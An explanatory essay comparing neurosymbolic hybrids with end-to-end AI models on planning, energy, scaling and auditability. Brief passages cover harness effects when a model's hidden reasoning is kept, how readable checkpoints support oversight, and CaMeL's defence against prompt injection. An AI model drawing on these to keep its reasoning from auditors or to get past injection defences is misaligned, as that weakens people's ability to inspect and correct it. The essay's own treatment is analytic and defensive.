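Nobody wrote the rules of the puzzle for the planner, which works from rules that the system infers from demonstrations. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the method, prints the rule it learned for moving a disk x₂ from x₃ to x₁:

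- Before the move, x₁ and x₂ must both be clear, x₂ must be on x₃, and x₁ must be larger than x₂.
- After the move, x₂ is on x₁, x₁ is no longer clear, and x₃ is.

Anyone can check this rule against the instructions on the box. The three systems had different training material:

| | End-to-end VLA | VLA with a plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 300 episodes, half of them full three-block games | The same 300 | 50 examples of stacking a block |
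| Additional information | The command "Play Towers of Hanoi" | A command for each step | Labels showing which arrangements a move connects |
| Who plans | The network | An outside planner | The symbolic planner |

The hybrid's training data included no complete games, but its labels identified the possible moves, which the VLAs had to infer from images.

### The results

| | End-to-end VLA | VLA with a plan | Hybrid |
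|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three blocks | 34.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Four blocks, not in training | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

The paper gives these as averages over 50 attempts, but 95% of 50 is 47.5, so some of the figures must come from a different number of attempts.

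Training the end-to-end VLA took about 19 kilowatt-hours, roughly 80 times as much as training the hybrid. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* rounds the hybrid's training energy to 1% of the VLA's. The VLA figure covers only adapting π0 to this puzzle. Including π0's original training would widen the gap, but that training also serves many other tasks, whereas the hybrid's skills are for stacking blocks.

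The VLA with a plan is the most informative of the three. It had correct plans and so did the hybrid, so planning can't explain why one finished no games and the other finished 95%. Most of the difference was in handling the blocks. If every move succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of completing seven moves is:

- End-to-end VLA: 0.87⁷ = 38% (observed: 34%)
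- VLA with a plan: 0.596⁷ = 3% (observed: 0%)
- Hybrid: 0.99⁷ = 93% (observed: 95%)

Small differences in dexterity are therefore enough to produce the main result. The moves weren't independent, since the end-to-end VLA usually either failed early or finished the game. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures more to inaccurate movements than to wrong sequences. They kept a default setting in π0's training software meant for a different kind of movement data, and report that switching it off left the overall pattern unchanged.

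Planning did matter with four blocks. By the same arithmetic, an end-to-end VLA would have finished about 12% of games if it had chosen the correct moves, but it finished none. The first block goes to the right platform in the three-block game and to the middle one in the four-block game. With four blocks, both VLAs still kept heading for the right platform, even the one whose instructions named the middle. They had apparently memorised the three-block game.

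### How far the puzzle favours a planner

This task suits a symbolic planner unusually well. One rule covers every move, the cameras capture everything that matters, and four blocks have only 3⁴ = 81 legal arrangements. The possible arrangements of a kitchen can't be listed this way. Duggan and colleagues limit their conclusion to fields with explicit procedures, such as industrial assembly.

Planning also doesn't have to use symbols that people can read. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, tested a physical robot on the four-disk puzzle. Their system groups camera images into a limited set of states, according to how easily the robot's controller can get from one to another, and then searches for the shortest path to the goal. The states have no names. The figures show how much of the puzzle each system completed, on average, in 18 trials:

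| System | Trained on full solutions | Trained on at most five moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a newer VLA | 23% | 3% |
| Cosmos Policy, which also predicts video | 76% | 5% |
| Search over learned states | 99.6% | 100% |

The VLA completed single moves every time, so it failed on the long sequence because of its length. Search solved that problem without any readable rules in the system. Some human structure did enter through the data, because a symbolic planner had generated the legal moves used for practice.

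The two successful designs give an auditor quite different things to inspect. The Tufts planner has a rule that a person can read and correct. In the system of Xu and colleagues, each state corresponds to a recorded camera image, so an auditor could look through the images but would find no explanation of why one move is allowed and another isn't. The capability came from searching a small set of states, and the Tufts design's readability was an extra.

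There is some evidence from less tidy tasks. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that when explicit planning rules restricted open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to currently possible actions, they did much better on household tasks than larger models that acted directly on images. In *NS-VLA* (2026), a hybrid completed 57.9% of a set of long manipulation tasks after the first step, compared with 25.0% and 40.9% for two kinds of ordinary VLA. In both cases, the hybrid's developers ran the comparison.

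### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in structure is a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and makes four observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
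4. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning on a much larger scale.

His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who assumes a fixed amount of it will find human knowledge valuable, but a few years later a general method can use far more computation and perform better.

It matters which knowledge researchers build in. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 had the rules of chess built in, and Sutton credits its win to massive, deep search. The planner in the Tufts hybrid similarly uses rules for which moves are legal and finds the solution by search, which Sutton counts as a general method. In the hybrid, even the rules were learned. Most of what people built into it was a format for rules and a division of labour, so the study is weaker evidence against the bitter lesson than it first appears.

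Built-in knowledge sometimes helps at first, but not always. It helped on the Tower of Hanoi, but concept bottleneck models that identify birds lost accuracy from the start when their concept lists left out something the task needed. Sutton's explanation for such losses is that the world is too complicated for anyone to list its important features in advance.

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, provide the best test of whether hybrids level off. They used tasks in which a network recognises symbols and a fixed program computes the answer. In one version, they trained the network for the task with Scallop, the logic language that keeps only the most probable derivations. In the other, they prompted a large general model to supply the symbols.

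Small general models did worse than the trained networks. Larger ones overtook Scallop on questions about family relationships and about scenes of simple objects. They came closer but stayed behind on adding five handwritten digits and identifying plants from leaves.

Part of Scallop's remaining lead on leaves is suspect. The program identifies a plant from the edge, shape and texture of its leaf, and training rewards any labels that lead to the right plant. Stein and colleagues asked ten people about leaves that Scallop had identified correctly and the general model had not. For about 60% of these leaves, most respondents disagreed with Scallop's description of the edge or shape. This is another reasoning shortcut, and it made the hybrid look more capable than it was. On the digits, a little visual noise made Scallop perform worse than the general models.

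This supports Sutton's view of the networks, since training a separate one for each task brings less and less benefit. But the program still helped. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate when it passed symbols to a program than when it reasoned in words, and it kept this advantage on longer problems. The models and the comparison are now old, so the same advantage may not exist for the models of late 2026.

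### A general model that makes its own symbols

Results from the past year support Sutton's last observation, that breakthroughs come from scale. In mathematics, general models now write proofs without a solver, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. These games are a much harder setting for a hand-made planner than the Tower of Hanoi, because nobody can build in rules that the games' designers keep secret.

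*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives two sets of scores, each from a different *harness*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information the model retains.

| Reasoning effort | Only the model's visible notes carry over | Its hidden reasoning also carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

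The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% should be attributed to differences in how the harnesses manage the model's context, not to symbolic reasoning or a better model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. For a fair comparison between the two models, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses their scores with the standard harness, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

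Comparing the two harnesses still gives some indication of how much a readable interface reduces performance. In the standard harness, whatever Astra learns about a game has to pass through notes that people can see. At maximum effort, this lowered its score by 36 percentage points. A model trained with this restriction might lose less, because OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning.

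Even the visible notes aren't easy to read. Astra invents a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to the game's mechanisms. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it also wrote its own maze solvers and planners. So a general model can build a structured part when it needs one, which is roughly what Sutton recommended. But because the model chooses the symbols, an auditor has to learn a new set for every game.

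### Is a coding agent already a hybrid?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has argued for hybrids for 25 years, draws the opposite conclusion from recent progress. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He points to its leaked source code, which has at its centre a 3,167-line file, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points. He also counts AlphaProof, and any language model that runs code to get an answer, as neurosymbolic.

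Marcus is right that the software around a model can matter a great deal, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. But we can't tell from the leaked file why Claude Code works well. To find out, someone would have to test the same model with and without the rules, and older models with the same rules, and Marcus cites neither test. The ARC-AGI-3 case is also awkward for his argument because the software that helped most worked by preserving reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

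The larger problem is that this definition of "neurosymbolic" covers almost any product that contains a language model, because nearly every computer program has if-then rules. Suppose one rule in a coding agent sets the colour of error messages, and another blocks the deletion of files outside the project folder. Both are symbolic, but only the second limits what the model can do, and neither explains why the model would try to delete those files.

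*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) offers a stricter test. A system passes if its computation has intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without special tools, and if changing a checkpoint's value changes what follows. A rule about colours fails this test, but the Tufts planner passes because a person can read the next move and replace it.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus is cautious about the Tufts study despite its headline numbers. He notes that the hybrid was purpose-built, and he wants a general system that can work out the structure a new task needs. He calls hybrids a starting point and says that Claude Code still can't be trusted.

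### Could hybrids scale?

Yang thinks hybrid architectures could avoid losing much capability if designers don't try to make everything readable. A network layer with d numbers can represent far more than d concepts by storing them as overlapping patterns that interfere only slightly. Requiring a separate number for each concept would limit the layer to d concepts. Requiring readable representations only at a few checkpoints avoids most of this loss, since the network can use any representation between them. In Yang's example, an assistant handles a refund request, and the company checks the amount before the assistant pays.

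This is a position paper without experiments, and it names three obstacles:

- Nobody has a set of symbols as broad as a language model's knowledge. The Cyc project began writing one by hand in the 1980s and never caught up.
- Existing hybrids mostly follow a fixed workflow for one kind of task.
- It is often unclear which knowledge belongs in rules. Whether a file matches its checksum is exact, but whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree.

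Yang's test requires the output to depend on the checkpoint but doesn't rule out other influences. If the assistant can also promise a voucher in its reply, the company can still lose money even though the refund amount is readable and correctable. Closing such paths makes the checkpoint a bottleneck, but it also tends to reduce capability.

Some researchers reject dividing a system into neural and symbolic parts. In the GPT-3-era magazine article *Neurosymbolic AI*, IBM's Asim Munawar says that having separate neural and symbolic systems communicate is "not the right approach". His team worked on networks in which each neuron also acts as part of a logical rule, so that training can discover new rules. In the same article, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, objects that training needs every module to be differentiable, meaning that small changes inside it change the output smoothly and measurably.

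LeCun's objection is serious for a system that learns as a whole, but engineers can work around it. DeepProbLog uses probabilities to make the rules differentiable, and the Tufts team trained the skills separately from the planner. Munawar's alternative would remove the handover between parts and whatever gets lost there, but it would also remove the place where an outsider can read and restrict the messages. The article gives no figures showing that the unified design is more capable.

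### Why few people build them

For an ordinary developer, the findings of Stein and colleagues are reason enough to prompt a general model rather than train a hybrid. Prompting takes an afternoon, while training a hybrid requires data, computing power and an expert to write the program. The hybrid may also lose its advantage when the next general model comes out.

A discussion on the forum site GreaterWrong, *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, gives several reasons why people concerned with AI safety mostly don't put up with that. The bluntest comes from a contributor who says nobody knows of a hybrid design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. The same contributor still considers the lack of research a big mistake, and attributes it to how daunting the work looks.

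Another contributor doubts that a safer design would change much even if it existed, because most of the money goes to current methods and a newcomer would have to reach the same capability before the large companies do. This contributor considers it more realistic to show quickly that the design works, is safer and would cause only modest delays, and then get a leading company to adopt it or buy the newcomer. Others reply that a design with strong guarantees would easily attract money and staff.

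CaMeL's separation of planner and data stopped nearly all the injected instructions in its tests, so the claim that no hybrid is safer is too broad if it includes security. The claim is harder to dispute for general-purpose systems. The Scientist AI has no trained version, and no gatekeeper of the kind ARIA first planned is running a physical system, so there are no measurements of how much capability a company would give up by adopting either.
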